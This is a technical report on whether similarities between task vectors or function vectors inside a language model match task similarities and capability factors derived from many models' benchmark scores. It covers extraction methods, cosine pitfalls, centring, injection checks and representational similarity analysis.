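# Comparing the similarity of task vectors with capability factors from benchmark scores

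## The question and the two kinds of task similarity

A language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. Researchers usually describe what such a model can do by giving it tasks and scoring its answers, and they eventually want to know which tasks are alike. Two tasks, such as giving the opposite of an English word and translating an English word into French, can be alike in two senses. The first concerns activity inside a single model. While the model works on a task, some internal pattern of activity encodes that task, and the patterns for opposites and translation may be close together or far apart. The second sense concerns only the scores of many models, say a hundred. Two tasks are alike in this sense if the models that do well on one also tend to do well on the other.

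Either sense yields a way of sorting tasks into groups. The question is whether the two sortings agree, and nothing guarantees that they do.

### Similarity inside one model

*In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors* (Hendel, Geva and Globerson, 2023) gives the example prompt "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →", which a capable model continues with "Yellow". In-context learning means performing a task from examples in the prompt, here two, without any change to the model's parameters (the numbers that training sets).

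Something inside the model has to carry the information about which task the examples show. A transformer, the design behind most current language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a long list of numbers for each token. Every layer of the network adds to that list, and the running sum is the residual stream. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, write the update at the last token of the prompt as

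$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + m_\ell + \sum_j a_{\ell j}$$

where $h_\ell$ is the state after layer $\ell$, $m_\ell$ is the output of a small feed-forward network in that layer, and $a_{\ell j}$ is the output of attention head $j$. An attention head is a component that moves information from one token position to another. The examples sit earlier in the prompt and the answer has to appear at the end, so the heads are the natural place to look for whatever encodes the task.

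A *task vector* is an activation vector that is taken from a model reading examples of a task and that makes the model do the task when inserted into another prompt. Hendel and colleagues took theirs from the residual stream at an intermediate layer and inserted it into a run of the model on a new query with no examples. Over 18 tasks, this kept roughly 80–90% of the accuracy of ordinary in-context learning, while the same models without examples or vector reached only 10–20%. The definition requires insertion to work because many activations correlate with a task, but most of them would not make the model do it in a new prompt.

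Todd and colleagues built theirs from attention heads instead. A *function vector* for task $t$ is

$$v_t = \sum_{(\ell,j)\in A} \bar a^{\,t}_{\ell j}$$

that is, the sum of the average outputs $\bar a^{\,t}_{\ell j}$ over prompts for the task, taken over the set $A$ of heads that most affect the answer. In GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters, the set holds ten heads. Adding function vectors to prompts without examples raised GPT-J's average accuracy on six tasks from 5.5% to 57.5%, and opposites and English-to-French translation were both among the six.

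Two such vectors $u$ and $v$ from the same model can then be set side by side with the cosine similarity,

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. There does seem to be structure to find. When Hendel and colleagues drew 50 task vectors per task from one model, varying the examples each time, the vectors for each task formed a cluster of their own, and tasks of one category (two translation tasks, say) lay near each other.

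It is less clear that the structure reflects the content of tasks. In *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2025) found that function vectors for multiple-choice opposites were close to those for multiple-choice category questions, and far from those for open-ended opposites. So a task's format (how it is presented and answered) can affect its function vector more than its content does. They also built *concept vectors* by summing the outputs of a few attention heads, chosen because they represent a relation similarly across formats. These vectors grouped opposites together much better.

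One trap is purely verbal. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, had already used "task vector" for something else, the difference between a model's parameters after and before fine-tuning (further training) on a task:

$$\tau_t = \theta^{t}_{\text{ft}} - \theta_{\text{pre}}$$

Hendel and colleagues deliberately reused the term "task vector". This report calls the older object a *weight-space task vector* because it behaves differently. Ilharco and colleagues found that the cosines between these vectors for different tasks were typically close to zero in an image model, with the largest exceptions among datasets that all involve reading digits. *DivMerge* (2025) treats near-zero cosines as common knowledge among people who merge models. Near-zero cosines can still be ranked, but the ranking depends on small differences, so activation vectors look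 better suited to this comparison.

### Similarity across many models

Performance-based task similarity is calculated from a *score matrix*, a table with one row per model and one column per task. The correlation between two columns measures the similarity of the two tasks. Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) calculated these correlations for 29 models and 27 tasks in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*. The correlations were largely positive, with a mean of 0.56, and generally strongest between tasks that a cognitive scientist had annotated as relying on the same ability. Other measures can also be used. *Vygotsky Distance* (2024), for instance, defines the distance between two tasks by how differently the same models rank on them.

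A table of 27 tasks has 351 distinct correlations, which is too many to take in, so researchers look for a few underlying quantities that would account for them. A *capability factor* is a latent variable, one that nobody observes directly, fitted to the score matrix so as to account for scores on several tasks varying together. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, put the idea in one line:

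$$B_{i,m} \approx \gamma_i^{\top} S_m$$

Here $B_{i,m}$ is the result of model $m$ on benchmark $i$, $S_m$ is a short list of that model's capability scores, and $\gamma_i$ contains the weight of each capability in that benchmark. The capability scores come from principal component analysis, which is closely related to factor analysis. Three scores per model captured about 97% of the variance in the results of 77 models.

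The weight of a task on a factor is its *loading*. In one of the solutions that Burnell and colleagues fitted, GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems, has a loading of 0.96 on a factor they read as reasoning and 0.04 on one they read as comprehension. Summarizing news articles has loadings of −0.09 on reasoning and 0.91 on comprehension. MMLU, a broad exam, has sizable loadings on both, at 0.64 and 0.45. A task's row of loadings is its factor profile. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) uses the term slightly differently, and says a factor "loads" on a benchmark only where the fitted coefficient is positive and significant.

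Factors and correlations are two views of the same data. If the factors are uncorrelated with one another and scores are standardized, the model implies

$$r_{ij} \approx \sum_k \lambda_{ik}\lambda_{jk}$$

so the correlation between tasks $i$ and $j$ is high when both have large loadings $\lambda$ on the same factor $k$. A comparison with the correlations is therefore indirectly a comparison with the factors.

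Often one factor explains most of the variance in benchmark scores. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports a factor analysis of 156 models on 10 benchmarks, in which a single factor accounted for 75% of the variance and every benchmark had a loading above 0.76. A factor on which nearly all tasks load is called a *general factor*. When there is one, models good at one task tend to be good at the others. By the formula above, loadings this high imply a correlation of at least 0.58 between any two of the ten benchmarks. Any grouping of the tasks therefore has to appear as differences among correlations that are all high.

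### Comparing the two tables

Both kinds of similarity can be represented as a task-by-task table. The *internal similarity matrix* shows how similar each pair of tasks' internal vectors are within one model. The *performance similarity matrix* shows how strongly scores on each pair of tasks correlate across models.

Representational similarity analysis (RSA), a method from neuroscience, can compare the two kinds of task similarity. *Representational similarity analysis* (2008) addresses the problem of relating brain recordings to computer models when nobody knows which unit of the model corresponds to which recording channel. The solution, as *Representational geometry* explains, is to calculate how similar the responses to each pair of stimuli are within each system, then correlate the two resulting tables, which avoids matching units to channels. The mismatch is worse here, since one table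 comes from activations and the other from benchmark scores, but the method still works because RSA only needs both tables to cover the same items.

A small example with invented numbers shows the arithmetic. Both tables are symmetric, so one grid can hold them, with cosines from one model below the diagonal and correlations across models above it.

| | Opposites | English–French | Singular–plural | Country–capital |
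|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Opposites** | – | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.58 |
| **English–French** | 0.55 | – | 0.62 | 0.80 |
| **Singular–plural** | 0.60 | 0.50 | – | 0.50 |
| **Country–capital** | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.25 | – |

Four tasks make six pairs. Rank the pairs by cosine, rank them again by correlation, and call the difference between a pair's two ranks $d$. Spearman's correlation for $n$ pairs without ties is

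$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)} = 1 - \frac{6 \times 12}{6 \times 35} \approx 0.66$$

Most of the disagreement comes from the pair of translation and capitals, which ranks first by correlation but only fourth by cosine. This may be because models that have seen more text probably get more French words and more capitals right, even if the studied model's vectors for the two tasks are rather different.

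The calculation uses ranks because cosines and correlations are not on a common scale. It leaves out the diagonal because every task matches itself perfectly, which would inflate the agreement. Opiełka and colleagues used the same calculation inside a language model, but they built their second table from labels (1 where two prompts shared an attribute such as the concept, 0 where they did not) rather than scores.

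The cosines in the lower half of the grid are computed within one model, whereas the correlations in the upper half are computed across models. Extracting the vectors from another model therefore changes the cosines but not the correlations, and changing the population of models does the reverse. In *Safetywashing* (2024), which examines what AI safety benchmarks measure, the correlation patterns among capability benchmarks differed noticeably between base models and chat models. A correlation can also be undefined for some samples. If every model in the sample turns singulars into plurals without a mistake, the task still has a usable vector, but its scores don't vary, so they can't be correlated with those of any other task.

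### Why run the test, and who has come close

A capability factor is a statistical summary and may not correspond to anything inside the models. Burnell and colleagues complained that a benchmark can show that a model does badly on certain tasks without explaining why. If tasks that load highly on a "reasoning" factor also had similar vectors inside individual models, the factor would have an internal counterpart that researchers could examine and manipulate directly.

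The comparison could also have a practical use. Finding the factor profile of a new task normally requires running a whole panel of models on it, while extracting a vector takes one model with open parameters and a modest number of prompts. If the two structures agreed closely enough, one could perhaps estimate the new task's profile from the known tasks with the nearest vectors. The formula of Ruan and colleagues would then turn that profile into predicted scores for every model whose capabilities are already recorded. This would still require many scored tasks and much more than a faint correlation between the tables.

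No published study seems to have compared the similarity of task vectors or function vectors with task similarity derived from many models' scores. The closest is *Qwen-Scope* (2026), by the developers of the Qwen models, which examines whether one can tell that two benchmarks test the same capabilities without scoring any models. Its internal measure is the overlap between the features that two benchmarks activate in a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that breaks activations down into a large dictionary of features with only a few active at a time. Across 28 pairs of benchmarks, this overlap had a Pearson correlation of 0.684 with performance similarity. That is encouraging, but the measure includes everything a benchmark's questions activate, whereas a task vector has to make the model do the task. *Understanding Task Representations in Neural Networks via Bayesian Ablation* (2025)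 differs in how it measures performance similarity. It correlates the accuracies on two tasks when the same parts of one network are switched off, so the variation comes from damage to that network rather than from differences between models.

The gap may exist partly because the two literatures use different tasks. Hendel and colleagues studied only simple tasks with one-token answers, and said it was still unknown whether their findings extend to harder cases such as arithmetic reasoning. Factor studies rely on benchmarks like GSM8K, whose problems take several steps to solve. Getting both tables for the same tasks will probably require scoring many models on the simple tasks, or finding out whether usable vectors exist for the benchmarks.

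In order, the procedure is:

1. Choose tasks that one can both demonstrate in a prompt and score, and vary their content and their format separately.
2. Extract a task vector or function vector for each task from one model, and check that inserting it makes the model do the task.
3. Compute the cosine for every pair of tasks, which gives the internal similarity matrix.
4. Score a varied set of models on the same tasks, which gives the score matrix.
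5. Correlate its columns to get the performance similarity matrix, and fit capability factors to the same scores.
6. Compute the Spearman correlation between the off-diagonal entries of the two similarity matrices.
7. Shuffle the task labels of one matrix many times and recompute the correlation each time, to see how often chance alone does as well (a *permutation test*).
8. Repeat the comparison after removing the influence of the general factor and of shared format, and again with vectors from other models.

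## Extracting task vectors and measuring their similarity

Researchers mostly obtain task vectors either by copying a hidden state at a single position in the prompt, or by searching for the attention heads that carry information about the task and adding up their outputs.

### Copying a hidden state

The method of Hendel and colleagues takes four steps.

1. Write the demonstrations $S$ (fruits with their colours, say), then a dummy query $x'$ such as "Plum", then an arrow.
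2. Run the model and record the residual stream at the final arrow after layer $L$. This is the task vector, $\theta = h_L^{\to}(S, x')$.
3. Start a new run on a prompt with nothing in it but a real query and an arrow.
4. At layer $L$, overwrite the arrow's state with $\theta$ and let the remaining layers produce the answer.

The dummy query matters because the first $L$ layers can attend to whatever stands before the arrow. If the real query stood there, the vector could already contain part of its answer. (Blocking attention to the query would be the obvious alternative, but Hendel and colleagues found that it worked poorly.) Leaving the demonstrations out of the new prompt closes the other leak, since the later layers could otherwise look the examples up for themselves. If the method works, the model's computation $T$ splits approximately into two parts,

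$$T([S,x]) \approx f(x;\,\mathcal{A}(S))$$

where $\mathcal{A}$ condenses the demonstrations into $\theta$ and $f$ applies $\theta$ to the query $x$.

This method retained 80–90% of ordinary accuracy on average across tasks, but much less on some of them. Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, translated English words into Spanish with 76% accuracy from demonstrations and 26% from the vector. GPT-J picked the last item of a list every time from demonstrations, but only 64% of the time from the vector. Such a vector holds only part of the task information that the model gets from demonstrations, so its cosine similarities with other vectors are hard to interpret.

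### Summing attention heads

Todd and colleagues start by finding out which heads matter.

1. Collect prompts for task $t$ on which the model already ranks the correct answer first. Average each head's output at the last token over these clean prompts, which gives $\bar a^{\,t}_{\ell j}$ for head $j$ in layer $\ell$.
2. Corrupt the prompts by shuffling the answers among the examples, so that nothing connects a word with the word that follows it.
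3. Run the model on a corrupted prompt $\tilde p$, replace the output of one head with its clean average, and measure how far the probability of the correct answer $y$ rises:

$$\mathrm{CIE}(a_{\ell j}\mid \tilde p) = f(\tilde p \mid a_{\ell j} := \bar a^{\,t}_{\ell j})[y] - f(\tilde p)[y]$$

4. Average this causal indirect effect over the corrupted prompts $\tilde P_t$ of each task, and then over all tasks $\mathcal{T}$, to get the head's *average indirect effect*:

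$$\mathrm{AIE}(a_{\ell j}) = \operatorname*{mean}_{t\in\mathcal{T}}\;\operatorname*{mean}_{\tilde p\in\tilde P_t}\;\mathrm{CIE}(a_{\ell j}\mid\tilde p)$$

5. Put the heads with the highest values into the set $A$, and sum their clean averages for task $t$. The sum is the function vector $v_t$.

Suppose the model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.10 on a corrupted prompt, and 0.16 when one head's output is set to its clean value. That head's effect is the difference, 0.06. A head that only tracks punctuation has nearly the same output on clean and corrupted prompts, so swapping in the clean value barely changes the probability and the head is left out.

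Todd and colleagues used only 10 of the 448 attention heads in GPT-J and 20 of the 1,024 in the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, an open model from Meta. The heads selected in GPT-J mostly attend to the answers in the examples, which is where one would look to work out what the task is.

Todd and colleagues add the function vector to the last token's state about a third of the way through the network, whereas Hendel and colleagues overwrite the state. Todd and colleagues also tried adding a plain average of hidden states. On prompts without examples, this gave GPT-J only 9.5% accuracy over six tasks, compared with 57.5% for function vectors. On prompts with shuffled answers, the gap was smaller, at 79.5% against 90.8%. The heads seem to give a cleaner signal, but this comparison does not include overwriting, which gave Hendel and colleagues much better results from hidden states.

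The cosine between two function vectors may partly measure shared answer vocabulary. When Todd and colleagues converted function vectors directly into words, the singular-to-plural vector gave plural nouns ("cards", "stocks") and the country-to-capital vector gave capitals. They then built artificial vectors that matched only the top 100 words. For opposites, accuracy fell from 48.2% with the real vector to 4.8% with the artificial one, so the vocabulary was clearly not enough to perform the task. For capitals, it fell only from 83.2% to 58.1%. Two tasks that both have cities as answers could therefore have similar vectors mainly because of those shared answers.

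### How far the clustering evidence goes

Hendel and colleagues gave two kinds of evidence for their clusters, both from LLaMA 7B, and the two are not equally good.

Histograms of distances show that vectors for the same task lie closer together than vectors for different tasks, which is good evidence that the method finds something stable. But each histogram pools the distances to all the other tasks, so we can't use it to check whether translation from French lies nearer to translation from Spanish than to singular–plural. An internal similarity matrix has to record the similarity between each pair of tasks.

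The evidence that tasks of the same category have nearby vectors is a t-SNE plot, which shows high-dimensional points in two dimensions. t-SNE converts the distances between points into probabilities that they are neighbours, then arranges the points in the plot to reproduce those probabilities. The probability is almost zero for any two points that are far apart, however far, so the layout of whole clusters is only loosely constrained and can change with the random starting positions. t-SNE also gives each point its own distance scale, which tends to make tight and loose clusters look about the same size. A t-SNE plot can show convincingly that a task's vectors are one another's nearest neighbours, but it is weak evidence about the distances between clusters, which should be calculated from cosines between the original vectors.

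Even if task vectors within a category really are close together, shared words might explain this as well as shared operations would. All six of the algorithmic tasks that Hendel and colleagues used involve single letters of the alphabet, and all four translation tasks pair English with French or Spanish.

Todd and colleagues have somewhat better evidence that the directions between task vectors are meaningful. They took the vector for copying the last item of a list, added the vector for naming the capital of the first country in a list, and subtracted the vector for copying the first item. The resulting vector should make the model name the capital of the last country. GPT-J did so 60% of the time with this vector, compared with 32% when it saw ten examples of the task and 15% with a function vector extracted for the task in the usual way. The same arithmetic failed for translating the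 last word into French (6%, compared with 45% from examples). So only some tasks seem to have parts that can be separated in this space.

### Choosing the layer, the heads and the demonstrations

Extracting a task vector from hidden states requires choosing a layer. Hendel and colleagues tried different layers on a development set, and accuracy peaked at a similar intermediate layer in all their models, regardless of size. Tikhonov, Oseledets and Tutubalina repeated the search on 1,000 tasks with Llama-3-8B in *One Task Vector is not Enough* (2025) and found the peak around layer 15. Accuracy peaked clearly there on classification and conversion tasks, but hardly varied between layers on editing and description tasks.

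The task vectors used for the internal similarity matrix should all come from the same layer. Choosing the best layer for each task is fine for getting the model to do the task, but it distorts the cosines, because the size of activations and the directions in use change from layer to layer. In *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, Li, Campbell and colleagues (2025) searched for a layer for each task when they measured accuracy, but used a single layer for all tasks when they compared the vectors.

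Late layers are a poor choice for extracting task vectors. Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026), in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, trained small transformers on sequences from a few known random processes and split the systematic variation in the hidden states into a part due to the task, a part due to the current token, and an interaction between the two. In one of the models, the interaction accounted for under 2% of this variation in each of the first three layers but 51% in the last. By the last layer, the task no longer has a single direction that stays the same across tokens.

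Function vectors avoid most of this, since the heads come from several layers and the sum doesn't depend on where one inserts it. One can use a single set of heads for all tasks or a separate set for each. Todd and colleagues use a single set, and so does *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025), which ranks heads by their mean effect over 37 tasks with 100 prompts per task.

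For measuring similarity, using a single set of heads for all tasks is much safer. Different heads tend to write in different directions, so if opposites and translation each had their own heads, a low cosine could just mean that the two sets barely overlap. That overlap might be interesting, but it is a different quantity. The drawback of a single set is that it may leave out heads that matter for only a few tasks. A head that raises the probability of the right answer by 0.40 on two tasks out of forty, and does nothing on the rest, has an average indirect effect of only 0.02. It may not be selected, which would leave those two tasks with poor vectors. The injection test described below should detect this.

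There is no principled way to choose the number of heads. Using too few can leave out part of the task, while using too many adds heads whose output is the same for every task, which raises all the cosine similarities. It is sensible to compute the similarity matrix with different numbers of heads, such as 10, 20 and 40, and check whether the task pairs keep the same ranking.

The number of demonstrations should also be the same for every task. Li and colleagues found that vectors taken after more examples usually restored more of the accuracy. In Gemma 3, an open model from Google, the vectors also tended to get shorter and vary less with more examples. The vectors for a task with 32 examples and a task with four would therefore differ for reasons unrelated to the tasks' content. The wording and answer format of the prompts also affect the vectors, which is why concept vectors use a different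 selection of heads.

### Subtracting the shared direction

All the vectors come from the same kind of position in the same kind of prompt, so they have a lot in common before any task enters into it. Write each one as a shared part plus a specific part, $v_t = m + d_t$, and assume for simplicity that the specific parts are perpendicular to $m$. If the shared part makes up a fraction $s_t$ of the squared length of $v_t$, then

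$$\cos(v_i,v_j) = \sqrt{s_i s_j} + \sqrt{(1-s_i)(1-s_j)}\,\cos(d_i,d_j)$$

With $s = 0.9$ for both, two tasks with nothing specific in common still have a cosine of 0.90. Such values are realistic, since a common component made up 80–95% of the vectors in a set of twelve from Llama-3.2-3B, one for each possible shift of a month along the calendar.

If every task had the same $s$, raw cosines would crowd together near 1 but stay in the right order, so a rank correlation would be unaffected. When $s$ varies, the order can be wrong. For example, suppose two unrelated tasks have $s = 0.9$, and two other tasks have $s = 0.7$ and specific parts with a cosine of 0.5. The unrelated pair has a raw cosine of 0.90, while the related pair has $0.70 + 0.30 \times 0.5 = 0.85$ and so ranks below it. This could easily happen in practice, because a task that the model has only partly identified from its examples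 probably has a small specific part.

The usual cure is to subtract the mean vector over all tasks before computing cosines. Yan and colleagues build this into their definition, in which the task vector is the average hidden state for a task minus the average over all tasks, after a long context. The vectors then sum to zero, and this has a consequence that is easy to misread. For $n$ centred vectors of equal length $r$ with average pairwise cosine $\bar c$,

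$$0 = \Big\lVert \sum_t d_t \Big\rVert^2 = n r^2 + n(n-1)\,r^2\,\bar c \quad\Rightarrow\quad \bar c = -\frac{1}{n-1}$$

If the centred vectors have equal lengths, the average cosine between pairs is −1/7, or about −0.14, for eight tasks and −0.5 for three, whatever the tasks are. A centred cosine of −0.14 in a set of eight therefore means that two tasks are about as alike as an average pair, not that they are opposites. If the lengths differ, the average can move away from these values, but centring still pulls it toward negative numbers. Three centred vectors also always lie in a plane, so the triangles in the plots of Yan and colleagues follow from the definition. Their finding is that hidden states move toward the correct corner as examples accumulate.

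The centred cosine between two tasks also depends on which other tasks are in the set. If six of the eight tasks are translations, the mean is close to a translation vector, and subtracting it removes most of what the six have in common, so they look less alike than they would in a mixed set. One way to avoid this is to compute the mean once over a broad, fixed collection, such as the forty or so tasks that Todd and colleagues assembled, and subtract that mean whichever tasks are under study. The average cosine is then free to vary. Raw cosines seem worth reporting alongside centred ones, since a result that appears in only one of them probably depends on whether the vectors were centred.

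### Checking the vectors

A task vector should be much the same when extracted from different prompts for the same task. One can check this split-half reliability by dividing each task's prompts in half, extracting a vector from each half, and comparing the two vectors.

The shared direction also inflates split-half cosines. With $s = 0.9$, two halves with no specific part in common would still have a cosine of 0.90, and by the formula above, a split-half cosine of 0.98 corresponds to a cosine of only 0.80 between the specific parts. So the vectors need centring first, with the mean computed separately in each half. A more direct check is to build an internal similarity matrix from each half and correlate the two matrices. If the ranking of task pairs by similarity changes between halves of the same data, it can't be expected to match anything derived from benchmark scores.

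A vector can be reliable even if the model doesn't use it, so its effect on the model has to be tested separately. Li and colleagues trained linear classifiers to recognise which of 14 tasks a prompt contained from the activation at a single token. The classifiers were almost always right, even at tokens that occur in every prompt regardless of task. But when Li and colleagues inserted those activations into a new prompt, most had no effect. On most tasks, only the colon directly before the answer gave a vector that made the model do the task. A similarity matrix built from almost any token in the prompt could therefore be reliable and clearly clustered, but for most tokens the vectors compared would not be task vectors.

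The causal test is to inject each vector and compare the model's accuracy with and without it, separately for each task. The comparison matters because a model may already do well without the vector. LLaMA 30B returned the first letter 96% of the time when given a list of letters and an arrow but no examples. With the task vector, it did so 98% of the time, so we learn almost nothing about the vector from this task.

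In a harder test, Hendel and colleagues gave the model examples of one task while injecting the vector of another task that takes the same inputs. When the examples turned verbs into the past tense and the vector was for "-ing" forms, the model produced the "-ing" form 95% of the time. When the examples gave the next letter of the alphabet and the vector was for capitalization, it produced the capital letter 77% of the time. Since the vectors usually overrode the examples, they must contain more than a general tendency to produce an answer.

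Even so, a vector can pass the usual checks and encode a different task from the intended one. A 2026 experiment asked Llama-3.2-3B to move a month forward by $k$ (with $k = 3$, March becomes June). When the examples used only September to December, the model could still do all twelve shifts from examples. The function vectors were stable, with split-half cosines of at least 0.99, and injecting them raised average accuracy from 0.08 to 0.26. But in 95% of cases, the model with the injected vector output a month adjacent to the one in the query, whatever $k$ was. Accuracy rose because an adjacent month is the right answer when $k$ is 1 or 11.

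The cause appears to be too little variety in the examples. Prompts drawn from all twelve months contained 8.6 different months on average, and their vectors mostly encoded the intended shift, while prompts from the four-month sets contained only three. But less variety made the other checks look better. The model's accuracy on its worst shift was 0.38 with all twelve months and 0.83 with January to June, and the vectors from the restricted sets were more stable.

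The experiment covers one model and one family of tasks, and the hidden-state method could not be properly tested because its vectors failed to steer the model at most shifts even with all twelve months. Still, the effect on a similarity study would be serious, because every cell in a table of twelve shifts would in fact compare slightly different versions of "name a neighbouring month". Catching this takes little extra work, since the injections already produce answers. One can score those answers against every task in the set that accepts the same inputs to see which task the model is really doing. The examples should also include as many different inputs as the task allows.

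In the same experiment, thresholds for what counts as a high value were sometimes more than a hundred times too low or too high when they were based on randomly generated vectors, compared with thresholds based on real vectors with shuffled labels. Real activations are very different from random directions, so the permutation test, which shuffles the labels, is the better guide.

### Tasks that one vector cannot represent

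Some tasks fail the injection test even when the vector is extracted carefully. Li and colleagues found two among their 14 simple tasks, both of which required counting the colours or fruits in a short list. With 32 examples in the prompt, the models had clearly learned to count them, but injecting the vectors recovered less than half of that accuracy in all three sizes of Gemma 3. The same two tasks failed in Alibaba's Qwen3 models. Perhaps counting needs a running tally across several tokens, which a single activation at the end can't restore.

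Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, describe another kind of failure and propose a reason for it. They combined a task with its inverse, so the model had to change lowercase letters to uppercase and uppercase letters to lowercase. Llama-7B did this perfectly when given examples. Task vectors scored 91% and 99% on the two directions separately but only 55% on the combination. They typically produced the right letter but did not reliably choose the right case.

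Their explanation is that an injected task vector acts like a single example, a weighted mixture of the examples in the original prompt. In a simplified transformer with linear attention, a single example can only produce a rank-one matrix $W = ab^{\top}$, whose outputs are all multiples of the vector $a$. Suppose $W$ sends $x$ to $y$ and $y$ back to $x$. Then both are multiples of $a$, so $y = cx$ for some number $c$. Applying $W$ twice gives $x = c^2 x$, which leaves only $y = x$ or $y = -x$. This fits the experiment's two exceptions quite well. Copying a letter ($y = x$) worked 98% of the time, and giving the opposite of an adjective (loosely, $y = -x$) worked 73% of the time. But the proof covers only the simplified model, and several of the two-way tasks were hard for Llama-7B even with examples, so I would treat the account as plausible rather than established.

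A single task vector can fail when the answer is longer. Tikhonov and colleagues had Llama-3-8B convert descriptions of cars into structured records with fields for colour, city and model. Injecting a single vector taken from the arrow before the answer had essentially no effect. The model's probability of writing the field name "color" was 0.00 with or without it. They then took hidden states from the answer in an earlier example, at the punctuation just before each item, and injected each at the matching point. The probability of "color" rose to 0.81, and that of the correct city rose from 0.54 to 0.93. The task evidently has several vectors, one for each step, and each appears just before its step.

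Li and colleagues saw the same thing when they chained unrelated tasks. The vector at the position before the answer made the model do the first task in the chain and usually none of the later ones. It was close to the vector for that first task alone, but distinguishable from it. So a cosine computed at that position for a multi-step task would mostly measure the similarity of its first step.

This matters for the comparison with capability factors because the benchmarks behind those factors contain many multi-step problems. One could average the vectors of all the steps or match steps between tasks, but nobody seems to have shown that either method gives a meaningful cosine similarity. It is safer to exclude tasks that fail the injection test and list them. The remaining tasks will skew toward short ones with a single operation, so a match found on them may not extend to the excluded tasks.

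### Familiar and unfamiliar tasks

Yan and colleagues raise the further problem that a low cosine may reflect a task's novelty more than its content. They trained small transformers and controlled exactly which tasks occurred in training. For familiar tasks, the hidden state was roughly a weighted average of the known task vectors, with weights close to the probability of each task given the sequence so far. Models trained on enough different tasks could also handle tasks absent from training, but the hidden states for those tasks were nearly perpendicular to the space spanned by the familiar task vectors.

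A low overlap means little by itself, since almost any two small sets of directions are nearly perpendicular in a space with many dimensions. Yan and colleagues found more persuasive evidence by removing each set of directions from a model that predicted rolls of biased dice. Removing the familiar task directions eliminated more than all of the benefit of context on familiar tasks, but only 12% of it on unfamiliar ones. Removing a small set of directions perpendicular to those eliminated 4% of the benefit on familiar tasks and 96% on unfamiliar ones.

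Yan and colleagues then looked for the same geometry in 12 pretrained language models. The familiar tasks were 12 of the word tasks from Todd and colleagues, such as opposites and English–French, and the unfamiliar tasks were versions of these with an unnatural change to the input word or the answer. As examples were added, the representations of familiar-task prompts moved toward the right task vector, while those of the altered versions stayed nearly perpendicular to all the task vectors. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that this part of the work is purely observational.

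If the pattern holds generally, a set that mixes natural and invented tasks will split into two blocks, and a task and its altered version may land in different blocks even though they share most of their content. The split could also produce a false match with benchmark scores. Invented tasks are probably hard for weak models and manageable for strong ones, so their scores may rise and fall together across models only because the tasks are all unusual. Familiarity would then produce the same two blocks in both matrices. It is better to use only familiar tasks, or to record how familiar each task is and check whether familiarity alone explains the agreement.

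### Weight-space task vectors as an alternative

Fine-tuning a model on each task and comparing the changes in its parameters avoids several of these problems. This method doesn't require choosing a layer or token, and multi-step tasks are no harder to include than simple ones. However, it requires a training run for every task, and Ilharco and colleagues found that the cosine similarities between the resulting vectors are mostly close to zero.

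With billions of parameters, we should expect cosines near zero. The cosine of two random directions in $d$ dimensions is typically about $1/\sqrt{d}$ in size, or roughly 0.00001 for seven billion parameters. So a cosine of 0.02 could be far from chance and still be of little use for ranking pairs of tasks, if repeating the fine-tuning with the data in a different order changes it by 0.01. Anyone who uses these cosines should repeat the training at least once for each task and check that the order of the pairs is stable.

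High cosines can mislead too, when the models share a training history. Suppose a developer trains a model on mathematics, which changes the parameters by $\delta_1$, and then trains the result on code, which adds a further change $\delta_2$. Measured from the original model, the two weight-space task vectors are $\delta_1$ and $\delta_1 + \delta_2$. Even if the two changes are perpendicular and equally long, the cosine is

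$$\cos(\delta_1,\ \delta_1+\delta_2) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}} \approx 0.71$$

and it comes entirely from the mathematics training that both models went through. A third stage of the same kind would have a cosine of 0.82 with the second. Subtracting the checkpoint just before each stage isolates $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$, and in this example the cosine drops to zero. The simplest way to avoid the problem is to start every fine-tuning run from the same base model.

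It is also possible to keep the fine-tuned models but compare their predictions. Chanda, Sureka and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Task Mixtures from Task Affinities*, do this in order to decide how much of each task to include in a training mixture. One of their measures takes the model $\theta_i$ fine-tuned on task $i$ and the model $\theta_j$ fine-tuned on task $j$, and tests each on the other's data:

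$$S_{ij} = \frac{1}{2}\left[\,\overline{\log\frac{P_{\theta_i}(y\mid x)}{P_{\theta_j}(y\mid x)}}^{\;\text{data of } j} + \;\overline{\log\frac{P_{\theta_j}(y\mid x)}{P_{\theta_i}(y\mid x)}}^{\;\text{data of } i}\right]$$

The bars denote averages over the examples. Each model normally does best on its own task, so the score is normally negative. It approaches zero as the two models become interchangeable. This may well be a more useful measure of how tasks interact than a tiny cosine between parameters. But because it measures behaviour, it is closer to performance similarity. Its agreement with benchmark correlations would therefore be weaker evidence of how the model encodes tasks.

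### Whether the structure replicates across models

If the internal similarity matrix differed in every model, a mismatch with the performance similarity matrix would be uninformative, and a match might be due to chance.

One can check this by correlating the models' internal similarity matrices, since they all cover the same tasks. Taking the cosine between vectors from different models would not work. The states of LLaMA 7B have 4,096 numbers and those of LLaMA 13B have 5,120, and even in two models of the same width the axes have no common meaning.

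Some broad features recur. Yan and colleagues (2026) studied 12 pretrained models from seven families, ranging from 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. Natural tasks separated from their altered versions in all 12, and the familiar task vectors generally accounted for most of the hidden state at middle depth, with Gemma-3-4B as the exception. The best layer for injection is also similar across models, and task vectors fail on the same counting tasks in Gemma 3 and Qwen3.

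With more examples, task vectors tended to become shorter and less variable in Gemma 3, but longer and more variable in some of the Qwen3 models that Li and colleagues tested. Qwen3 also seems to keep some usable task information at an earlier token, where Gemma 3 has almost none.

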